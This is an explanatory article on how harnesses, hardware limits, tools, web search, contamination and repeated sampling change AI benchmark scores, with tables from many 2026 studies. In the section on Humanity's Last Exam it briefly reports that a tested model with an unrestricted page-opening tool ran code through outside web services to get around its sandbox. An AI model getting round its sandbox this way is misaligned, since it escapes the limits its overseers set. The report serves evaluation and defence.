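*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench. With the model fixed, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and only that largest gap was even borderline distinguishable from chance. But the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness. Changing the model instead moved pass rates by 4 to 10 points and changed token use by a factor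 of at most 1.3. In these results, the model affected accuracy about as much as the harness did, but the harness had a far larger effect on token use.

Vats and Golev's 8 points may understate how much harnesses can affect accuracy, because they gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt, which is normally part of the harness. The harnesses also failed in different ways, whichever model they ran. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Two systems with the same pass rate could therefore leave a user with quite different problems.

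Price isn't the only reason Bulut's results differ from those of Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues' regression gives each model the same effect on every benchmark, even if the model is good at coding and poor at browsing. Most of the harnesses ran on a single benchmark, so their effects can fit that benchmark's peculiarities. This difference probably tilts the result towards the harness. Many of the harnesses were also specialists, and the study compared them with one general-purpose harness. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, a weaker baseline would have made the specialists look even better, and some specialists may fit their own benchmark too closely to work well elsewhere.

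*How good is your harness?* is harder to reconcile with Bulut, since both use Terminal-Bench 2.0. It concludes that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. This gain depends on the top of each list, while a variance share depends on the overall spread, but that difference can't explain the whole disagreement. With Bulut's variances, the best of 45 harnesses should beat an average one by about 1 in log-odds, and the best of 55 models by about 3.5. The two analyses may cover different entries or start from different points. For example, someone who already has one of the strongest models gains little from switching to the best one.

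### Testing every combination

Researchers can avoid the gaps in leaderboards by running every model in every harness themselves. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models and seven harnesses on 274 tasks, such as cleaning sales data or checking expense claims against a policy. Nine of the models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In each of the five strongest harnesses, the best model scored 11 to 15 points higher than the worst.

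Models with higher average scores also tended to vary less between harnesses. Small models can be especially sensitive to the choice of harness. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 on command-line tasks in a harness designed for small models, but 25.0 in OpenHands, which has more complicated tool formats.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each combination. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variance, the harness for 12 percent, their interaction for 12 percent and differences between repeated runs for 18 percent. This interaction is Bulut's pair effect, measured on average scores instead of log-odds. Some of it is noise, because three runs are too few to average out all the luck. In a design of this size, luck alone would produce an interaction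 share of about 6 percent.

The shares varied widely by task. For finding a fact in a long medical history, the harness accounted for 25 percent of the variance, or 40 percent with the interaction. Wang and colleagues also show that the result for this task depends on which models are compared. With all five models, switching the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as switching the model. With only the three models featured in their main results, and the same tasks and harnesses, it produced 1.45 times as much.

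Better harnesses helped mostly by preventing runs from ending without an answer, and usually didn't make the model's answers more accurate. On the calculation and history tasks, the answer rates of the best and worst harness differed by up to 54 points. On the questions that every harness answered, scores typically differed by only 2 to 6 points.

Wang and colleagues also built a simple harness whose parts they could switch off one at a time. When they stopped it from summarising old messages, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on web-browsing tasks dropped from 44 percent to about 5, because the conversation outgrew the limit on input length. The harness also displayed a running plan on every turn, and this single component produced a pair effect. Removing it made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on those tasks, but GPT-OSS-120B gave up much sooner without it, and its success rate fell by 18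 points to roughly zero.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked whether changing the harness affects results more than rerunning the same system. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically altered the result on 13 percent of tasks, and rerunning the same system altered results equally often. They also tested four of the models on 445 easier tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Claude Code sends the model the most text at each step and mini-SWE-agent the least, yet their pass rates differed by 0.2 points on average.

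This is strong evidence that mature coding harnesses have become similar in accuracy for many models. It is weaker evidence about the gap between a mature harness and a crude one, or about tasks that require something only some harnesses provide. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, keeping a model's reasoning and summarising its history made a very large difference.

### When rankings reverse

A harness is most likely to change the order of two models when they are close in ability. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that the harness often matters more than the model, tested three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard. They built three harnesses, ranging from a bare loop without retries to one that checked each step and could return to an earlier state. The scores are the percentage of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

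| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

On average, changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. Zhang and colleagues also compared each pair of models under each pair of harnesses, and switching harnesses changed the models' order in six of nine cases.

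The 7.8 depends heavily on the design, which combined similar models with deliberately unequal harnesses. The reversals are weaker evidence than they appear, because four or five out of nine would be expected if the three models were equally good and luck alone decided their order in each harness. In the improved harness, Kimi K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 by half a point, a difference of one task in one of the two runs.

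Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and comparable frontier models, and it is plausible within those limits. The limits also exclude most of the variation between models, so experiments with a wider range of models, like those of Yao and of Wang, don't refute it. In practice, the claim matters most at the top of a leaderboard, where models are often this close and readers care most about the order. The order is much more stable when models are further apart. Bulut found 15 cases in which two models had both run in the same two harnesses, and the order reversed in only two, both times with small gaps.

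Yao and colleagues found both patterns. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses and second in the other, so a buyer could have identified the strongest model with almost any of them. But Kimi-K3 came ninth out of ten in Claude Code and joint third in OpenCode.

Large reversals do happen when a model and a harness fit together unusually well or badly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran each combination of model and harness four times on 45 SWE-bench tasks. In OpenAI's harness Codex CLI, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored 36.1 percent and MiniMax M3 scored 30.6. In OpenCode, MiniMax M3 led by 62.8 percent to 32.2. Which harness suits MiniMax M3 better also depends on the benchmark. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning with a lot of information, it scored 87.0 percent in Codex CLI and 21.0 in OpenCode.

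Sometimes harnesses score differently for a mundane reason. In Liu and Han's tests with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses, apparently because it didn't resume responses that had hit the output limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

In other cases, the difference lies in how the system approaches the task. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave systems the code and data from research papers and asked them to reproduce the results. In a harness called CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 percent on the 39 tasks and GPT-5.4 scored 51.3 percent. In OpenCode, they scored 82.1 and 84.6 percent, a difference of one task. GPT-5.4 ran at a higher reasoning effort in OpenCode, but this probably mattered little, since it scored above 90 percent at every effort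 level in a third harness, Codex CLI. Its method changed more. In CORE-Agent, it read the answer from an image of a chart in 56 percent of runs, often after abandoning the original code, compared with 1 percent in Codex CLI.

A gap between harnesses can also come from a time limit. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re corrected faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released version 2.1. On that version, moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Raising the time limit for each task closed the gap, so the model could solve the tasks in Terminus 2 but had needed more time. A tester could therefore report a large harness effect or none, depending on the time limit.

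### Changing only the machine

Even with the same model and harness, the score can depend on the computer. Terminal-Bench 2.0 specifies the processing power and memory for each task. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), official submissions may not override these limits or the time limits. But testers can enforce the same limit in different ways, as engineers at Anthropic discovered when their scores didn't match the leaderboard's.

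Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains that a container, the sealed-off environment for a task, has two memory settings: the amount it is guaranteed and the amount at which the computer shuts it down. Anthropic set both to the benchmark's specification, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the specification temporarily. On Anthropic's machines, as many as 6 percent of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

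The engineers then ran one Claude model in one harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specification to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

Giving tasks up to three times the specified resources mainly made the test more reliable. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of tasks, but the success rate changed no more than it would by chance. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway, so preventing the crashes led to few additional solutions.

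The extra resources began to make the tasks themselves easier above three times the specification. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest must come from runs that would have finished under the tighter limit, but without a correct solution. With more memory, the system could install large software packages, start resource-heavy processes and run demanding tests.

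In one task, the system must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models first install the usual Python packages for data analysis. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in tools, which needs far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that happen to take the second approach, an advantage that disappears when the limit is generous. Anthropic found that more resources helped its other models too, by varying amounts, but it hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies, so it is unclear how often the machine's resources would change a ranking.

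The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic suggests guaranteeing each container the specified resources and shutting it down only if it reaches three times that amount, which prevents most accidental crashes without making the tasks noticeably easier. It advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points on benchmarks of this kind until testers document and match their machines.

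## What do search and other tools add?

The harness also determines which tools a model can use. A tool can carry out a step the model has planned, such as a long calculation, or supply a fact the model lacks. It can also return the finished answer if somebody has published it. Benchmarks usually give full marks in all three cases, although only some of these answers are good evidence of what the model can do.

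Suppose an exam question describes a 3 kg block of niobium at 90 °C that goes into 2 litres of water at 20 °C, and asks what temperature they settle at if no heat escapes. The metal loses as much heat as the water gains. It takes about 265 joules to warm a kilogram of niobium by one degree, and about 4,186 for water, so

final temperature = (3 × 265 × 90 + 2 × 4,186 × 20) ÷ (3 × 265 + 2 × 4,186) ≈ 26 °C

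A model that remembers both constants can write down this formula and leave the arithmetic to a calculator. If it doesn't remember the constant for niobium, it can search for that value and then do the same. Or it can paste the question into a search engine, find it on a homework site with a worked solution, and copy the answer, 26.

If the examiner changes the block's mass to 5 kg, a system that only copies will get the question wrong. But it can be hard to distinguish looking up a fact from copying an answer. For example, a page that works through the same problem for copper provides more than a missing constant but less than the answer. Software such as a proof checker helps differently, by testing a draft answer.

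### Calculation, code and cropping

The simplest way to measure what tools add is to remove them and run the benchmark again, which is called an ablation. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports one for MatSciBench, a set of materials science problems. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74 percent with tools and 38 percent without them. In the same paper, changing the prompt moved scores on several benchmarks by only 5 to 9 points.

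The paper's explanation is that engineering benchmarks combine calculations that depend on tools with questions about images. A benchmark that marks only the final answer penalizes an arithmetic error as much as a wrong formula, so the 38 percent score probably understates how much materials science o4-mini knows. The 74 percent score is more useful to an engineer who will give the model a calculator.

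Current models still depend heavily on tools for some tasks. Chartography is a set of 100 questions about specialised charts, such as contour maps and wind roses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives Chartography scores with and without a tool for cropping the image and a sealed-off computer where the model can run code.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
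| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |

Cropping helps the model see small details and code helps it measure them, but neither tells it what a wind rose means. Most of the models' failures without these tools were presumably failures to read the chart precisely. Tools also reduced Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 from 13 points to about 3. Someone who saw only the scores with tools might think the two models read charts equally well.

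Tools made little difference on ArXivMath, where models give final answers to research-level mathematics problems. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33 percent without tools and 93.88 percent with them, a difference of five answers out of 196 (49 problems, each run four times).

An ablation shows what a tool adds only if nothing else changes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives three scores for Fable 5 on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 prompts about real documents. The model scored 29.8 percent at first, 72.7 percent with an internal harness and 87.6 percent with Python tools. If the last run used the same internal harness, the harness added 43 points and Python added 15, but a reader who saw only the lowest and highest scores could easily credit Python with all 58.

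### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects. The questions were meant to have clear answers but be ones that, in words quoted by Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, "cannot be quickly answered by internet retrieval". When the exam launched, OpenAI's o1 scored highest, with 8.3 percent. AI companies now often report two scores on it, one for the model alone and one with tools.

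The top three rows below come from Anthropic's September system card. The rest come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
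| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |

With tools, Fable 5.1 could search the web, open web pages, run code, and call its tools from a program. The gain therefore combines the effects of search and calculation, and these two scores are not enough to separate them.

Because the questions are public, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss them, including pages about the benchmark, web archives, code search engines and a translation service that can display copies of other pages. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed every transcript for answers taken from pages about the exam, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong. Marking them wrong may be slightly too strict, since the model being tested might have solved some of those questions anyway, but the review may also have missed some cases.

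Anthropic also restricted the page-opening tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. In internal testing, it had found that a model with an unrestricted version could run its own code through outside web services and so get around the limits of its sandbox.

Tools helped the newer Claude models less. Tools closed 22 percent of the gap between Opus 4.6's score without them and a perfect score, but only about 10 percent for Fable 5.1. Newer models may no longer need to look up some facts that older ones did, or search may not help with the questions they still miss. The test conditions also changed. In April, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question with compaction, while Fable 5.1 was limited to 1 million tokens without compaction.

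Tools can also change the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by more than four points without tools, but trailed both when all three had tools. Anthropic generally takes its rivals' scores from their own reports or from public leaderboards, so the companies probably used different search tools and blocked different sites. Gemini may have trailed because it was worse at using search or because its search tool was worse.

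OpenAI published a score of 57.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra with tools but no score without them, so readers can't tell how much the tools added. Refusals can also complicate comparisons. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 53 percent in an independent test in which it refused 9 percent of the questions. If the testers counted refusals as wrong answers, it got about 58 percent of the questions it answered right.

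### When the answers are on the web

Search-time contamination happens when a system finds a benchmark's questions or answers on the web during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied it on six sets of medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba agent that searches the web in many steps and leaves a full record of its actions. They distinguished three grades of leakage.

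| Grade | What the search turns up | How Wang and colleagues detected it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark metadata | A link to a site that hosts datasets or exam questions, or that names the benchmark | Matching the link against a list of patterns |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer | Measuring the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question |
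| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | Asking another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to judge the page |

The researchers checked the answer detector against human labels on one of the sets, Medbullets. It found 83 percent of the real leaks and raised no false alarms. The metadata grade is much looser, since any search result from GitHub, which hosts all kinds of software, can trigger it before the agent opens a page.

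The next table gives the agent's scores with and without the web. The last two columns, which combine several of the paper's categories, cover the questions for which it found an explicit answer.

| Questions | Without web | With web | Answer found | Accuracy when found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA (1,273) | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 | 97% |
| MMLU, medical part (544) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 | 98% |
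| MedMCQA (2,089) | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 | 95% |
| MedXpertQA (2,450) | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 | 74% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part (149) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 | 100% |
| Medbullets (298) | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 | 89% |

Wang and colleagues write that once the agent had found the answer, its accuracy exceeded 95 percent regardless of difficulty. That is roughly true of four of the sets, but not of Medbullets or MedXpertQA. Copying an answer can go wrong because some websites list the options in a different order. The agent sometimes picked the wrong option at first and corrected itself a turn or two later.

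The paper's headline claim is that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4 percent. This figure apparently comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8 percent on all 149 questions but 20.8 percent on the 77 with no sign of leakage. Treating the difference as inflation assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard.

There is good reason to doubt this. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions where its searches had turned up links to benchmark sites. This is probably because hard questions led to more searches, which turned up more links, rather than because the links hurt its performance. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent did better on questions where such links appeared, but with so few questions the difference could easily be luck.

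Counting the leaked answers avoids much of this problem. With the web, the agent answered 14 more of the 149 questions correctly, and it had found an explicit answer to only three. The detected leaks therefore explain at most three of the 14 extra correct answers. Removing those three questions lowers the score from 24.8 to 23.3 percent. On MedXpertQA, detected leaks explain at most 17 of 298 extra correct answers. The detector misses some leaks, but it would have to miss most of them for leaks to explain most of either gain.

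The count is less decisive for the older sets, which exam-preparation sites and forums have copied for years. The agent found answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, which could explain the whole 15-point gain. But it scored about 85 percent on the remaining questions, compared with 72.5 percent on the full set without the web. If the remaining questions are about as hard as the full set, most of the gain on MedMCQA didn't come from leakage either.

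Leakage can also be common without changing the score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, but search raised its score only from 97 to 99 percent because the system could already answer nearly all the questions without it.

A third system, Valyu, returned no leaked answers on MedQA, perhaps because it seems to search curated sources such as medical papers instead of the general web. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of such papers, its leakage rate was 78 percent. It is debatable whether this should count as contamination, since a doctor who asks a research question would want the system to find the study that answers it.

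Wang and colleagues recommend that testers give every system the same closed collection of documents, publish the full search record and restrict access to benchmark questions. A closed collection makes comparisons between models much fairer, but it doesn't test all the skills needed to search the real web, where a system has to decide which of many poor sources to trust.

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

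In October 2025, a similar confusion about what a system had found publicly embarrassed OpenAI. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. When Bloom listed a problem as open, he meant only that he didn't know of a published solution.

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney used thousands of queries to GPT-5 to look for solutions that Bloom had missed. They reported finding solutions to ten problems listed as open, and significant partial results on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Many readers understandably took this to mean that the model had solved them, but it had found papers in which other people had solved them. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

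The searches themselves were useful because Bloom could correct his list and nobody needed to spend months on a problem that had been solved decades earlier. A few days before, Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, had accurately described an earlier find as a literature search that turned up a solution about twenty years old.

By January 2026, AI systems had begun to solve some of the open problems themselves. After some of the early AI proofs, mathematicians found an older solution in the literature, so the same confusion as in October could also arise when a system had produced its own proof.

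More recent results weaken this doubt. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240, which Julia Stadlmann had only recently lowered from 246. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. Both results build on earlier methods, but Astra couldn't have copied the bound of 186 from earlier work, because the record was 240.

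### Does finding an answer count?

Some people conclude from cases like the October episode that retrieval isn't intelligence, and that testers should switch off search before they measure a model. Their best argument is that if half of a system's score comes from copying answers, the score is a poor guide to how it will do on new problems. A system that relies on finding answers will fail when nobody has published one, as with most research questions.

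The usual reply is that people also get credit for finding and using sources. Lawyers look for precedents, and doctors check the literature before they treat a rare disease. Finding the right source can take real understanding, because an old paper may state the crucial result in different terms or mention it only in passing. Some benchmarks test search itself. On BrowseComp, where the answers are hard to find on the web, OpenAI lists scores of 91.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 87.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.

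The reply is convincing about search in general. Most of Tongyi DeepResearch's extra correct answers on the hardest medical questions came without a leaked answer, so it evidently found relevant information and used it. But the reply doesn't justify Weil's announcement. GPT-5 deserves credit for finding and recognising an existing solution to a hard problem, but this is weaker evidence that it could solve such a problem than producing the solution itself would have been.

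Switching off search doesn't fully separate reasoning from retrieval either, because the answer may be in the model's training data. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility for ArXivMath, whose 49 problems came from paper abstracts posted in June 2026. The training data of Mythos 5.1 extends into that month. To test how a system does when it can neither find nor remember the answer, testers need problems with no published solution, such as those First Proof uses.

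## What do repeated attempts add?

A system can also try the same task several times. Running each task eight times and having a second model pick the best result helped raise the invented Heron's score from 74 to 90 percent. Extra attempts make it more likely that at least one is right, but the score improves only if someone or something then picks that one. Many published figures measure only how often at least one attempt is right, on the assumption that the right one will be picked.

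### From one attempt to k

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 10 percent chance per attempt, five attempts give a 41 percent chance of at least one success, and 32 attempts give 97 percent.

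Testers don't know p, but they can put the observed success rate into the formula instead. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the result is too low on average. Suppose p is 50 percent, so pass@2 is really 75 percent, and a tester estimates it from two attempts. The tester will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The formula turns these into estimates of 0, 75 and 100 percent, which average 62.5 percent when weighted by how often each occurs.

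The paper's solution is to record n attempts, count the c successes, and work out what fraction of all possible groups of k attempts contains a success. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, then C(n − c, k) of those groups contain only failures, and

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

In the example this gives 0, 100 and 100 percent, which average out at the correct 75. With ten attempts and two successes, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78 percent. The estimate varies less when n is well above k. It also needs n to count separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using the number of test cases for a single program as n, because that measures something else.

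A benchmark's average score is not enough to predict its pass@k. If every task has a 10 percent chance of success, 32 attempts solve about 97 percent of the tasks. If half the tasks have a 20 percent chance and the other half have no chance, the average is still 10 percent, but 32 attempts solve only about 50 percent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that treating every task as having the average chance of success gives the highest possible pass@k for that average. Any spread in difficulty lowers the true figure, because extra attempts add little on easy tasks and nothing on impossible ones.

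Extra attempts can raise a score substantially. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 percent within four. If all the tasks had been equally hard for Sol, four independent attempts would have solved 96 percent. Evidently Sol nearly always solves some of the tasks and nearly always fails others. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0 to 99.2 percent, so few of the tasks it missed the first time were beyond its ability.

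The spread in difficulty also limits how much repeated runs can improve an estimate of a model's average. In the data that Bay and Yearick analysed, 10,000 attempts at each problem were worth about two per problem for estimating how a model does on problems of that kind. Adding problems usually improves the estimate more than adding attempts.

### The right answer is in there somewhere

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to repeated attempts. It tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system had solved 43 percent. Across several models and kinds of task, the share of tasks solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude.

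The 56 percent figure counts a bug as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's tests. A developer with a new bug may have no such tests, and so no obvious way to choose among 250 different patches. Pass@k measures how often a system would succeed if someone could always recognise a correct attempt. That condition nearly holds for code with good tests and for formal proofs, but in other tasks the system has to choose an attempt itself.

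The simplest method is to return the most common answer. This often helps a lot, as the first three rows below show. The first two are from Bay and Yearick, and the third is from *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026). MATH-500 consists of competition mathematics problems, and GSM8K of school word problems.

| Model and benchmark | Attempts | One attempt | Most common answer | At least one right |
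| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| A model of about 1B parameters, GSM8K | 32 | 20.9% | 45.5% | 77.2% |

These are small models, and some of the successes in the last column are presumably lucky guesses, since GSM8K answers are short numbers that a model could hit by chance in 10,000 attempts. Still, on MATH-500 the vote returned the right answer for only about half of the problems on which the model had produced it, and the vote stopped improving after about 64 attempts.

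It stopped because a large vote returns the answer the model gives most often. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and a model gives 15 in 35 percent of its attempts, 12 in 40 percent, and other numbers in the rest. A single attempt is right 35 percent of the time, but a vote over hundreds of attempts is almost always wrong. More attempts make the vote less accurate, even though they make it nearly certain that at least one attempt gives 15.

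Voting can pick the correct answer even when most attempts are wrong, because that answer only has to be more common than any other. If the correct answer appears in 30 percent of attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 10 percent, a vote over many attempts will nearly always be right. Voting often succeeds in this way. Llama-3.2-1B was right more than half the time on only 20 percent of the MATH-500 problems, and more than half of the vote's correct answers came from problems that the model usually got wrong. *DIANOIA* (2026) states that voting amplifies errors whenever the chance of success is below 50 percent, but that is true only if there are two possible answers.

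Voting also fails when correct answers don't match each other. Two programs can both fix a bug without sharing a line, so they count as separate answers with one vote each. In *DIANOIA*, a vote among five attempts added only 2 points on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

The gap between how often a system produces a right answer and how often it chooses one can also grow with the number of attempts. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that at least one of 16 attempts was right on 68.9 percent of a set of hard geometry problems, while a weighted vote chose a right answer on 38.0 percent. That gap of 31 percentage points was up from 22 with eight attempts.

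### Asking the model to choose

A model can also read and judge its own attempts, which works for programs and essays as well as numbers. The judge has to be very accurate when right answers are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 attempts are right and the judge misjudges a random 10 percent of them. On average, it accepts 4.5 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted answers are right. Making 1,000 attempts doesn't change that proportion. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the general version of this limit. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, reversing 10 percent of a perfect judge's verdicts cut the score with 32 attempts from 77.2 to 53.1 percent, and reversing 30 percent cut it to 28.7 percent.

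Real judges may do worse than that, because their errors aren't random. A model that writes a wrong answer may well also judge that answer to be correct. On the geometry problems, trained judges ranked a correct answer above the strongest wrong one only 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models judge answers much better by comparing two than by scoring each alone. In one programming problem, only 4 of 16 attempts were right, but the model gave 12 of them 10 out of 10. The scores were therefore nearly useless, and the model chose a program that was too slow. The researchers instead use a tournament in which the model rates two attempts side by side, and a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. Later rounds pair attempts with similar records, as in a chess tournament, because those outcomes are the least certain.

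With 16 attempts per problem, GPT-OSS-20B scored 66.1 percent on the programming benchmark CodeContests when each attempt was scored separately and 73.3 percent with the tournament. The tournament can use more calls to the model, but it also scored higher when both methods had the same number of calls. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45 percent on programming benchmarks with the tournament and 33 percent with separate scoring.

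On SWE-bench Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each bug and judged them without running any code. Taking the first patch solved 26.3 percent of the bugs. Scoring each patch separately raised this by only 2 points, to 28.3 percent, while the tournament raised it to 33.3 percent. On another problem, the tournament found the only correct program among 16, which no vote could have done.

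Tournaments have weaknesses too. A knockout among n attempts needs only n − 1 contests, but *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) points out that the result depends on how the attempts are paired. Using several model judges helps less than one might hope, because models share many of their errors. Extra contests may not help. In *OpenDeepThink* (2026), comparing every pair among 20 candidates worked no better than giving each about four contests.

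A model can instead merge its attempts into a new answer. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes training a model to do this, so that it can recover a correct answer that only a minority of attempts reached. Merging can also combine the good parts of several failed attempts. But Singh and colleagues found that when a model merged its attempts repeatedly, the share of problems with at least one correct answer left in the pool fell at each step.

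### Ten short runs against one long run

Most of these experiments also give the system with more attempts more computing. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tried to hold computing equal. Working mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, they tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They compared one long run with ten separate runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. A task counted as solved if any answer submitted in any run was right, so both columns below assume someone can recognise the right answer.

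| Benchmark | Total token limit | One run | Ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |

Splitting the tokens across several runs helped most on the two benchmarks where the model just answers a question. On the others, the model has to work in a computer environment, and a run that is too short achieves nothing. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better than a single run only when the total exceeded 23 million tokens.

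The two large gains probably overstate the advantage of splitting, because the two versions had the same token limit but may not have used the same number of tokens. A run ended early if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, and most unsuccessful runs ended this way. The single run therefore often left tokens unused, while the ten-run version could start again nine times.

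The model that graded HealthBench was also unreliable. Compared with two stronger graders, it marked 17 percent of answers too high by more than a fifth of the scale, and about as many too low. This can inflate pass@10, which needs only one success in ten attempts, so a single grade that is too high can be enough. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of pass@10. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader almost never accepted a wrong answer, so the gain there doesn't have this problem.

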